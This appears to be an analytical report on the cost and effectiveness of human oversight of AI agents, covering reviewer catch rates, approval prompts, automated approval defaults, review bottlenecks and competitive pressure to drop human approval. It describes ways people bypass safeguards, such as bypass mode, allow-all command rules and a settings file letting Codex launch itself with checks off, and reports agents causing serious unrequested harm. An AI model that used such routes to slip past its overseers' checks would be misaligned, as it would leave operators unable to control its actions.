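In the first study, people used the agent on several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the correct answer.

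The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People caught 39 per cent of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and several accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. They caught 65 per cent when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but they took longer. The tasks differed between the types of summary, so the comparison is rough.

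The third study used results from a newer model, GPT-5, and half of the answers were wrong. An improved screen with a linked checklist raised overall accuracy from 73 to 77 per cent and cut the average review from 233 to 221 seconds. But the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either screen. Accuracy rose only because people rejected two fewer correct answers with the new screen. When they missed an error, they were also more confident with the new screen, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, than with the old one, at 3.6.

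A review of nearly four minutes costs about $6.50 at $100 an hour. If it catches 54 per cent of errors, it is worth doing only when the expected loss from an unchecked answer is above $12.

| Experiment | What people reviewed | Harmful or wrong items | Catch rate | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands | One per session | 14% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Single actions | Half | 45% | 16 seconds |
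| Hossain and colleagues, best screen | Single actions | Half | 76% | 33 seconds |
| Yan, every action approved | Single actions | 7 of 18 | 60% | 8 seconds |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Finished answers | Half | 54% | Nearly 4 minutes |

The higher rates all come from experiments in which harmful or wrong items were common, and in the last experiment people also knew that their job was to find errors. Someone who approves a coding agent's commands at work may see thousands of harmless commands for every dangerous one. Anthropic's rate of 14 per cent is probably a better estimate for that person, even though the testers had no stake in the outcome.

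### When people improve the agent's work

The break-even rule counts only the harm that a reviewer prevents, but a reviewer can also help an agent that is stuck. *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 27 web tasks. The agent proposed each step and carried it out after at most five seconds unless the person objected. The person could also take over for a few steps and then hand back control.

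Using GPT-4o, the agent completed 48 per cent of the tasks alone and 95 per cent with human help. People working without the agent completed 89 per cent. Those helping the agent intervened 0.73 times per task on average and took 1.1 of the 7.5 steps themselves, compared with 9.9 steps for people working alone. However, the three people who helped had co-written the paper and knew the system well. They also had to watch the agent throughout, and the step count leaves out that time.

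*Magentic-UI* (2025), a paper on the agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later used, reports a much larger gain per intervention. Help raised the agent's completion rate on 162 research questions from 30 to 52 per cent, and the agent asked for help in only 10 per cent of tasks. But the helper was a second AI model simulating a user, with access to notes on how a person had solved each question. This simulated user also commented on the agent's plans and supplied the final answer in 18 per cent of tasks, so the 10 per cent figure understates its contribution.

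*Cocoa* (2024) reports a study of an AI research assistant that lets people edit its plan and share the steps with it. Sixteen researchers tried it in a laboratory, and seven of them then used it for a week. In the laboratory, the researchers edited 28 of the 86 steps. They found the tool easier to steer than a chat assistant using the same kind of agent, but didn't rate its results as significantly more useful. The study didn't test the agent working alone, so it can't show what the editing added to the agent's output.

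These results are old for such a fast-moving technology, and better agents probably gain less from the same help. In CowPilot, the small model Llama 8B scored 4 per cent alone and 81 per cent with help, a bigger gain than GPT-4o's, but people had to take nearly half the steps. By July 2025 the best agents working alone scored about 80 per cent on the benchmark used for Magentic-UI, though on a different set of its questions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, working alone, scored 72.6 per cent on a newer test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task.

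Human help could still improve the results of an agent that fails a quarter of its tasks. But nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a 2026 model, and the study with GPT-5 suggests that a newer agent's remaining errors can be hard to spot.

### Expert review of professional work

For longer tasks, *GDPval*, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, compares the time and cost of work with and without expert review. It uses 220 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and accounting. An expert needed an average of 404 minutes per task, at a cost of $361. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes, and reviewing its work took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86.

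If someone could use every result unread, GPT-5 would be 90 times as fast as the expert. But graders preferred its work to the expert's in only 39 per cent of cases. The paper therefore also calculates the time when the expert reviews each result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model time + review time + (share rejected × time by hand)

With GPT-5 this comes to 360 minutes, so the work goes only 1.12 times as fast. Most of the lost speed comes from redoing rejected work, which takes 246 minutes on average, more than twice as long as the review. If the expert instead lets the model keep trying until a result is good enough, the work goes 1.39 times as fast and the cost falls by a factor of 1.63.

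Later models produce better work. A 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* reports that the best model matched or beat the experts in about 74 per cent of comparisons. It gives no new review times, and EconoTimes (2026), in an article on the test scores of OpenAI's newer model GPT-6 Astra, notes that the company published no GDPval result for it. Keeping the 2025 times and changing only the share of results that the expert accepts gives a rough projection:

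| Results accepted | Expected time | Speed-up | Review's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 minutes | 1.12 | 30% |
| 74% | 219 minutes | 1.85 | 50% |
| 100% | 114 minutes | 3.6 | 96% |

The second row is generous because, unlike the 39 per cent figure, it counts ties as acceptable. Still, the pattern matches the speed-up formula from the economic models, with review taking a growing share of the time as agents improve.

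The figures were calculated with formulas because nobody timed experts doing their jobs under the different arrangements. The review time is how long graders took to compare two pieces of work and explain their choice, which is probably longer than an ordinary check takes. But the calculation also assumes the reviewer's verdict is always right, although graders agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time, and it ignores the review an expert's own work would normally receive.

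The calculation also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. Other experts judged that about 3 per cent of GPT-5's losing results, or fewer than two in every hundred results overall, would be catastrophic if someone used them, for instance because of a wrong diagnosis. If a reviewer caught all of these, reviewing every result at $86 each would pay for itself on those cases alone if a catastrophic result cost more than about $4,700.

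### Work lost to refusals and narrow permissions

Experiments have barely measured how much work agents leave undone because of narrow permissions. Yan's figures come closest, but they mostly concern human refusals. Agents completed 94.1 per cent of the required actions when people approved each one, and 96.9 per cent when the AI model let routine ones through.

A 6 per cent loss adds up over a long task. If all 11 required actions were essential and refusals fell at random, only about half of the simulated days would have ended with every action done, compared with about 70 per cent under automated approval. The real difference is probably smaller, because some people refuse many actions and others almost none.

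The participants who wrote their own rules hardly tested strict limits. They chose "never" for only 16 of 140 rules, and 10 of those covered private data, which no required action needed. Yan separately tested software that applies such rules by reading each tool's description. The software wrongly blocked 4 per cent of the tools outside a forbidden category, on a test set that included many ambiguous tools.

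Hossain and colleagues also had their software block suspicious actions without asking anyone, and they describe the loss of legitimate work as small. Neither study covers a coding agent with no network access, which could lose much more legitimate work.

### What nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to have followed expert reviewers for several months while they were responsible for real systems. The reviewers described above were volunteers, paid testers, members of the public or company employees, and most took part for an hour or less. An expert who knows the system and is responsible for it should catch more problems, but months of harmless prompts should make that expert catch fewer. It is unclear which effect would be stronger.

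The evidence on cost has a similar gap. Anthropic reports that business customers using automated approval produce about 25 per cent more code changes, but those customers chose to use it. A fair test would randomly assign teams to human or automated approval and compare how much useful work they finish. It would also record how long agents wait for busy reviewers, and which jobs people never give to an agent because of the approval prompts. *Magentic-UI* acknowledges that measuring productivity would take long-term controlled trials of this kind.

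Measuring how often reviewers catch harmful requests that occur naturally would be slow. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, 50 reviewers who each answer 100 prompts a day would see one harmful request every two days, so collecting 100 cases would take 200 working days. Anthropic's method would be quicker. A company could occasionally replace the text of a real prompt with a dangerous command that will never run, and record whether the person responsible for the system refuses it.

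## What records of agents at work show

Companies have not published a trial of that kind, but some have published records of how their staff and customers use agents. The most detailed come from Anthropic, which studied its own workforce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions, where an employee directs the agent, worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that agents in those sessions spent 80 per cent of the elapsed time waiting for a person's input.

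### Why 80 per cent waiting is not an 80 per cent loss

The agents could produce five times as much without that waiting only if all of it were lost output. The real loss is much smaller, partly because elapsed time can include nights. Suppose an agent works for three hours during the day and waits for one, so it is idle 25 per cent of the time. If the employee leaves the session open for another 15 hours overnight, the idle share rises to 84 per cent, although the day's work is the same.

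The six-to-one figure suggests that something like this is happening. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) explains that the figure excludes waits longer than 30 minutes and is based on a 40-hour week, so it amounts to 240 agent hours per employee per week. If those hours were all running time, and running time were a fifth of the time sessions were open, the average employee would have 1,200 hours of open sessions a week. That is an average of 30 sessions open at once during working hours, or about seven if they were spread around the clock. Either many sessions stay open outside working hours, or the 240 hours include a good deal of short waiting.

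The share of time agents spend idle also depends on how many of them people start. In the earlier example, an agent needs 10 minutes per task and a reviewer needs 30, so the reviewer can review 16 results in an eight-hour day. One agent would be idle for 67 per cent of that day. Ten agents would be idle for 97 per cent of it, and the reviewer would finish no more work. An idle agent costs very little, so an employee loses almost nothing by opening more sessions than they can attend to.

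Much of the waiting has little to do with permission. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, describes agents waiting for instructions, for someone to confirm a result, or for the next direction. An agent that has finished one job and has no other is not losing time to oversight. Approval prompts are probably a small part of the total, since automated approval is the default for Claude Code inside Anthropic. If a tenth of the waiting were for permission, removing that wait would shorten sessions by 8 per cent; if half were, it would shorten them by 40 per cent.

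The software engineer Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Hochstein also highlights an engineer's complaint that agents ask for trivial help as urgently as for serious help, like a child who wants a juice box opened while another has cut a finger. This is costly because a person who can't tell which requests are urgent will sometimes leave an urgent one waiting. Better sorting of requests would reduce the cost of delay without removing any approvals.

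Output grew quickly while these agents were waiting. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that engineers' commits, the recorded changes to a project's code, rose fivefold in six months. To separate the effect of AI from the company's growth, the study compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not yet adopted them. According to 华尔街见闻, the adopters' commits rose significantly, and developers removed or reversed the agents' code within 90 days about as often as handwritten code.

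Token Runner notes the study's own caveats that more code isn't necessarily better code and that employees did not adopt the tools at random. Commits probably overstate the gain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but readers can't fully check its conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the outside evaluators found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

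### Reading what agents produce

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents write. Hochstein gives the figures for several departments, based on a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
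| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who did nothing but read, at 250 words a minute, would get through about 9 per cent of the output. If someone had to read every word before the company could use it, engineers would lose more than nine-tenths of what their agents now produce. Approval normally requires much less reading, because a reviewer can skip the agent's working notes and look at the result. But 250 words a minute is a speed for ordinary prose, and people read more slowly when checking a contract or a program for errors.

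Employees have responded by writing standing instructions, building dashboards and setting agents to check one another. The share of interactive sessions spent on this "meta-work" rose from about 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026, and Hochstein reports 29 per cent for infrastructure teams. Only part of this is a cost of oversight. Writing a specification for a group of agents is ordinary management, which would be necessary even if the agents needed no supervision. The figures also count sessions, so they don't measure how much time employees spend on this work.

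When people read only a fraction of what agents produce, oversight depends on whether someone can notice a harmful action and stop it. Anthropic proposed a way to track this in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the company's ability to oversee and intervene in agents' actions on its own systems, how much AI research is done by AI, and how the company divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains the concern behind the oversight measure, which is that agents now hand dozens of tasks to other agents and AI could move from collaborating with people to making the consequential decisions. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), puts Claude's share of leadership in the company's AI research and development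 at 26 per cent.

The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measures from inside the company. None of them measures the economic cost of oversight. A company could improve its oversight by making agents wait for people or by adding automated monitors that take up nobody's time, and these two changes would affect output very differently.

### Output under automated approval

Comparing people who answer approval prompts with people who don't gives a better idea of how much the prompts reduce output. Anthropic reports 25 per cent more pull requests for business customers with automated approval. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that a colleague often reviews before it joins the main code. If automated approval caused the whole difference, prompts had been reducing these customers' output by a fifth, for example from 125 pull requests to 100.

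Auto mode probably didn't cause all of the extra code its users shipped. Keen users are more likely to try a new mode, and they would probably ship more code in any mode. People with long, well-defined tasks also have more to gain from it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in only when needed. This engineer is hardly a typical customer. Some adopters had already switched their approval prompts off, which creates a bias in the other direction. They had little waiting left to save, so including them understates how much time prompts took from the people who answered them.

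Vorwerck, who writes for Anthropic, also reports that agents now work nine times as long between interruptions as they did under the previous default. Most of this increase follows from the design, because automated approval removes the prompts that used to interrupt them. If people still give agents the same work, the increase implies that prompts made up about eight in every nine interruptions. But people probably give longer jobs to an agent that can finish them unattended.

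Agents' longest runs were also growing before the default changed. Anthropic found in separate usage data that the longest 0.1 per cent of Claude Code's uninterrupted turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Nearly all shorter turns stayed about the same length, so the trend affected only the most ambitious uses.

Even if the figures are taken at face value, output rose by only 25 per cent with a ninefold reduction in interruptions. Many prompts must have been quick to answer, or people must have done other work while the agent waited.

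For some jobs the gain is much larger. The Nuro engineer's agent ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. With nobody awake to approve its commands, an agent in Manual mode would have stopped at the first prompt and lost most of those seven hours. Someone still had to read the pull requests in the morning.

### Approval rates and serious harm

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of prompts for single actions but only 61 per cent of plans. Anthropic suggests that many of them click through the single prompts by reflex. The tester experiment supports this, but the approval rate alone doesn't. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, a perfectly attentive reviewer who refused only harmful actions would approve 99.99 per cent. At that rate, the 3 per cent that users refuse must include many commands that were merely unhelpful. If each prompt takes 15 seconds and a user's time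 is worth $100 an hour, users spend about $14 worth of time reviewing prompts for every one they refuse.

The two rates also describe different situations. People tend to ask for a plan when a job is large or unclear, so the first proposal is more likely to need changes, and rejecting it is a normal way to improve it. But rejecting a plan can save hours of work in the wrong direction, while refusing a single command usually saves much less. A company therefore probably gains more per minute of review by requiring approval for plans than for single commands.

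Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3 per cent) than with automated approval (2.4 per cent). Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a production database. The gap held at every severity level the company tested. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

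These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk across all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1 in 100 manual sessions and 3 in 100 automated ones, 10,000 manual sessions would include 6.3 with serious harm and 10,000 automated ones would include 7.2. Automated sessions would have the higher rate of serious harm whenever the systems flag them more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, and Anthropic does not give the two flagging rates.

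Users' choices make manual approval look worse than it is. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches from automated to manual approval when a session touches production infrastructure. If others do the same, manual sessions contain more of the work where mistakes are serious. Session length biases the comparison in the opposite direction, since automated sessions probably contain more actions and so more chances to do harm. The data are good evidence that automated approval has not caused a surge of damage, but weak evidence that it more than halves the risk.

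Vorwerck's interviews also show which approvals people keep when they are free to drop them. Besides the Gusto engineer's checks on infrastructure, the Nuro engineer reads each code review before it goes out under his name. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, excluded emails and chat messages to other people from automated approval. A vendor chose to feature these customers, but their choices fit the break-even rule because they spend their own time where a mistake would be costly or hard to undo.

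### From pull requests to released software

When agents write more code, reviewers have more to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer in June 2025 set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

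The target had very little effect at first. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, then kept growing with practice. The company reached its target in the tenth month. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. He and his colleagues caution that the size of the effect is uncertain because the tools were not assigned at random, and that pull requests are only a proxy for productivity.

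Output rose, although the simplest bottleneck model predicts that reviewers would hold it at its old level. The load on each reviewer doubled, and within months automated review covered more of the code than human review did. Suppose a developer used to spend five hours a week reviewing colleagues' work. Reviewing twice as many pull requests with the same care would take ten hours, and the extra five hours are an eighth of a 40-hour week. The pull requests had also become larger, which would add to the time. The company avoided at least some of this extra work by relying on automated review.

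A study by He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, so lighter human review did no obvious damage in the short run. *Agentic Code Review* cites industry data that look worse. Median review time rose by 441.5 per cent, the ratio of incidents to pull requests by 242.7 per cent, and the number of pull requests merged without any review by 31.3 per cent. According to the essay, nobody had decided to stop reviewing, but reviewers could not keep up. It also warns that the companies behind such figures sell to this market. Both findings could be right, because reversals count only the errors that someone notices and chooses to undo.

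Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the effect of AI on both coding activity and software releases. They combined public data on more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's usage records and compared each AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Using the previous year avoids a comparison group with many undetected AI users. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 per cent. Adding agents that finish tasks alone brought it to 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent.

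| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Human approval can explain at most the last part of this decline, from 2.5 to 1.3. Review can't account for the fall from 17.3 to 2.5, because a colleague reviews a pull request after the developer has submitted it. Approval prompts can't either, because they slow the writing of code and would lower the first figure in the table. If review caused all of the fall from 2.5 to 1.3, it would be preventing 48 per cent of potential releases, and removing it would nearly double releases.

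The real share is probably much lower. A team that publishes a new version every month can put twice as many changes into each one without releasing more often. People also have to decide what to build, test the whole product and launch it. A lone developer may have no second reviewer to wait for. Demand also matters. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four marketplaces but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months, and faster review would not obviously change that.

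They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the work that AI speeds up and the human effort at the next stage. This is a tight limit. In the simplest version, with equal weights on the two inputs:

output = (½ × AI work^−3 + ½ × human work^−3)^(−1/3)

If AI work and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling AI work alone raises output to 1.21, and no amount of AI work can raise it above 1.26. With the elasticity of one half from the earlier speed-up formula, the ceiling would be 2. But the estimate covers all human effort at each stage, so it can't separate compulsory approvals from other human work, such as meetings about what to build next. The study also leaves out most companies' internal software, where formal review is probably more common than in public projects.

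### A range for software

The cost depends heavily on what a rule requires people to do.

| Rule | Estimated loss in software |
|---|---|
| A person answers a prompt before most actions | 5–20% of pull requests |
| A person reviews every finished change | 0–48% of releases, probably in the lower half |
| A person reads everything the agent writes | Over 90% of engineers' agent output |

The lower figure for prompts counts only the time people spend answering them. Anthropic writes that developers have to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day in response to prompts. A hundred decisions at 15 seconds each take 25 minutes, or about 5 per cent of an eight-hour day. The upper figure assumes that automated approval caused all of the 25 per cent difference in pull requests. The true cost could still be above 20 per cent, because neither figure includes the work people never give to agents.

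Approval prompts probably reduce software releases by less than they reduce pull requests. In Demirer and colleagues' data, 2.5 times as many pull requests were associated with 1.3 times as many releases. If the same relationship holds for smaller changes, 25 per cent more pull requests would mean about 7 per cent more releases, and prompts would reduce releases by between 1 and 6 per cent. A company that speeds up its agents but not the later stages of development gets only the smaller gain in releases.

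All of these are gross costs for the tools of 2025 and 2026, and faster agents would raise the share lost to review.

### Other kinds of work

For other office work, the evidence is mostly people's own estimates. One account executive at Anthropic thought Claude had automated about 20 per cent of their routine work, such as drafting emails and updating the customer database, according to 华尔街见闻. Another employee reported having time for 30 per cent more customer meetings. Neither estimate measures how much more the agents could have done without approval.

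Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. This suggests that the cost of requiring approval depends partly on how a company organises its work, but interviews can't show how long agents wait for approval or how often people read what they approve.

Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software, and it is hard to say whether they would be too high or too low. Anthropic's marketing staff could read all of their agents' output in 12 hours a week, so full human review would take far less of their time than it would of engineers' time. But programmers can run automatic tests and undo a bad change, while nobody can unsend an email to a customer, and a mistake in a contract may stay hidden until there is a dispute.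 Companies do not seem to have published approval rates, waiting times or catch rates for agents that handle contracts, invoices or customer accounts.

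## Commercial pressure to remove the limits

Many users of coding agents stopped answering approval prompts before vendors changed the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from late 2025 and early 2026, before Claude Code had an automated reviewer. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent.

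Part of that rise probably reflects who keeps using the product. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start, and some people who had a bad experience will have stopped using it.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Watching is a form of oversight, but it is a weak defence against sudden damage because nobody can interrupt a deletion that takes a second. Most interruptions also seem to be attempts to steer the agent, and the most common reason, at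 32 per cent, was to supply missing context or a correction.

The longest turns nearly doubled in length by January, then became somewhat shorter as the user base doubled. The earlier growth was steady between model releases, so better models can't fully explain it. Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. A company that sells agents could sell more work if customers allowed that extra autonomy.

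Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without an approval prompt. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which permits nearly as much. Anthropic does not make clear whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. If they cover all users, nearly half had made the prompts almost useless, but if they cover only rule-writers, about a quarter had. Sixty-two per cent had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

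OpenAI's staff got around the prompts in similar ways. Trębacz and colleagues found a settings file that always allowed Codex to launch another Codex session with the checks turned off.

### How sellers changed the defaults

Anthropic first reduced the number of permission prompts without changing who answered them. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* announced a sandbox for Claude Code. The sandbox reduced prompts by 84 per cent in Anthropic's internal tests, according to Develeap's *Claude Code Sandboxing*.

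In March 2026 Anthropic previewed automated approval for customers on its Team plan, but recommended using it only in isolated environments. Five months later, after further testing, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans and stopped charging those customers for the reviewer's computing. In late October the company announced the same default for most Claude apps, which people use for much more than programming. The change has been slower for large organisations. In August Anthropic planned to switch Enterprise customers within about a month, but in late October it was still promising to email their administrators before the change.

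OpenAI has kept a person as the default reviewer in Codex. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, recommends the setting in which Codex asks for approval for most tasks. Users of the desktop app have to enable automated review or full access in the settings before either appears in the menu. But Codex asks much less often by default than Claude Code did under its old default, because Codex can edit files in its workspace and run routine commands without approval.

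Trębacz and colleagues give the example of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the other 720 would have interrupted a user in the default mode. Automated review reduced the interruptions to 3. By April, automated review covered most of OpenAI's own use of the Codex desktop app, measured by the amount of text processed.

OpenAI's always-on agents depend even less on prompts. AI Guild Blue's *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026) describes Dots, introduced on 29 September, which keep working in the background after a user sets a goal. Users must still do a few tasks themselves, such as changing a password. For the rest, OpenAI advises them to always review consequential work, but they have to decide which work is consequential.

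### Why unattended work is worth more

An agent that can run without its user can work more hours. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. An agent that needs its user nearby is limited to those 20 hours, while one that doesn't could in principle run for all 168 hours in a week, more than eight times as long. Few people have that much work to delegate, and someone still has to review the results, but running the agent for one seven-hour night a week would add 35 per cent to its hours.

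When customers pay by usage, the seller's revenue rises roughly in line with the agent's work. Under a flat monthly fee, extra hours of agent work use more of the seller's computing power, and the seller gains only if customers upgrade or stay longer. Anthropic's decision to absorb the cost of the automated reviewer suggests that it expects customers to do so.

Revenue also helps pay for the next model. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year and OpenAI's at three- to fourfold, and notes that more revenue means more money for computing power. A seller whose agent stops too often could therefore lose customers now and have a weaker model later. It is unclear how many customers would switch suppliers over approval prompts.

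Some employers want fewer prompts for safety as well as speed. Gusto adopted automated approval because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypass mode. Since mid-May, the automated reviewer has refused at least one action in about 10 per cent of Gusto's sessions. An Anthropic employee quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez described "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. Someone under that pressure has little reason to read each prompt slowly.

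The software company PostHog has an agent that approves code changes and sends any containing listed keywords to a person. *How much can you delegate to agents?* (Yoon, 2026) explains that how much the company delegates depends on how easy the work is to check and how easy a mistake is to undo. When both are easy, the agent can run by itself, and Yoon writes that everything is accelerating towards this. But Yoon rejects the idea that a better model should get more freedom on every task, comparing it to skipping the seat belt because the car is nicer.

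### What an AI developer would give up

AI companies have another reason to avoid slow agents, since agents help build the next model. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to estimate how much agents help. It took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main estimate, based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

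These figures allow a rough estimate of how much approval would slow such a developer. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI contributes 0.8 of the extra 1. If approval prompts cut the agents' contribution by a fifth, the top of the earlier range for pull requests, the pace falls to 1.84, a loss of 8 per cent, or about a month of progress a year. If people had to read everything that agents wrote and the contribution fell by nine-tenths, the loss would be more than four months a year.

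A calculation in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) supports the smaller figure. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Cotra reasons that for overall progress to go twice as fast, research on better methods must go two to three times as fast, because the growth of training compute has not sped up. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must become four to nine times as productive, and perhaps ten times once the easy ideas have gone. In this model, cutting labour by a fifth slows research on methods by about 11 per cent and overall progress by 8 or 9 per cent.

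The tenfold figure may be too high. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated that an eightfold rise in code output would make researchers only 2.3 to 2.9 times as productive, before any discount for wordy or barely useful code. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence for the acceleration involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

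Losing a month each year matters more if rivals don't lose it too, because a developer that falls behind also gets its better agents later. Anthropic avoids most of this delay because its internal default is automated approval. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR's assessment found that the company's own work was still accelerating. His call is consistent with that finding if he thinks a slowdown is worthwhile only when competitors join it.

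### Firms that would prefer to keep people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that competition can remove people from decisions even if nobody intends it. As AI systems become faster and better at making decisions, firms gain by handing authority to them. A firm that keeps strict human oversight falls behind, possibly until it can't compete. Investors move money to firms that can grow by adding computers instead of staff. Employers also stop training people for work they expect AI to take over.

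A hypothetical market with two firms shows how this could happen. The table gives each firm's annual profit in millions of dollars.

| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A 10, B 10 | A 5, B 12 |
| A drops approval | A 12, B 5 | A 8, B 8 |

Firm A earns more by dropping human approval whether or not firm B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore drop it and earn 8 instead of 10, because competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers while they still suffer accidents. A mandate requiring both firms to keep human approval would restore the 10. Firms in this position might welcome such a mandate if their rivals also had to obey it.

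With different numbers, both firms would do better to keep approval, for example if each firm that dropped it had to pay a further $4 million for harm to other people. Competitive pressure to drop approval is also weaker when the difference in cost is small. If customers prefer a software company's product for other reasons, approval prompts that reduce its releases by a few per cent are unlikely to bankrupt it.

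Usage data from early 2026 only partly fit the argument. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73 per cent of the actions that agents took through its programming interface, though it thinks its method overstates human involvement. The share was lower for complex tasks (67 per cent) than for the simplest ones (87 per cent), partly because approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply.

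*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios like the one in Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. A serious accident followed by a strict mandate would interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to resist by using their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

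Anthropic has advised policymakers against requiring human approval of every action, arguing that this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The low catch rates in its later experiment support that advice, but the company stands to gain if governments follow it.

### What keeps approval in place

Liability makes a company pay for more of the harm its agents do, but it may not make anyone read approval requests carefully. A company can easily show a court or a customer's auditor a log in which a named employee approved every action, whether or not the employee read the requests. AI Guild Blue makes a similar point about risk committees, which readily understand a button marked "Approve". Fear of liability could therefore keep human approval in place even as reviewers catch a smaller share of harmful actions.

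Auditors could ask for better evidence than a signature. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) proposes that security teams keep a table of what each agent may do alone, who is accountable for that decision, and when the permission expires. An auditor can check this table even when no one has approved the individual actions, and someone has to reconsider each permission when it expires.

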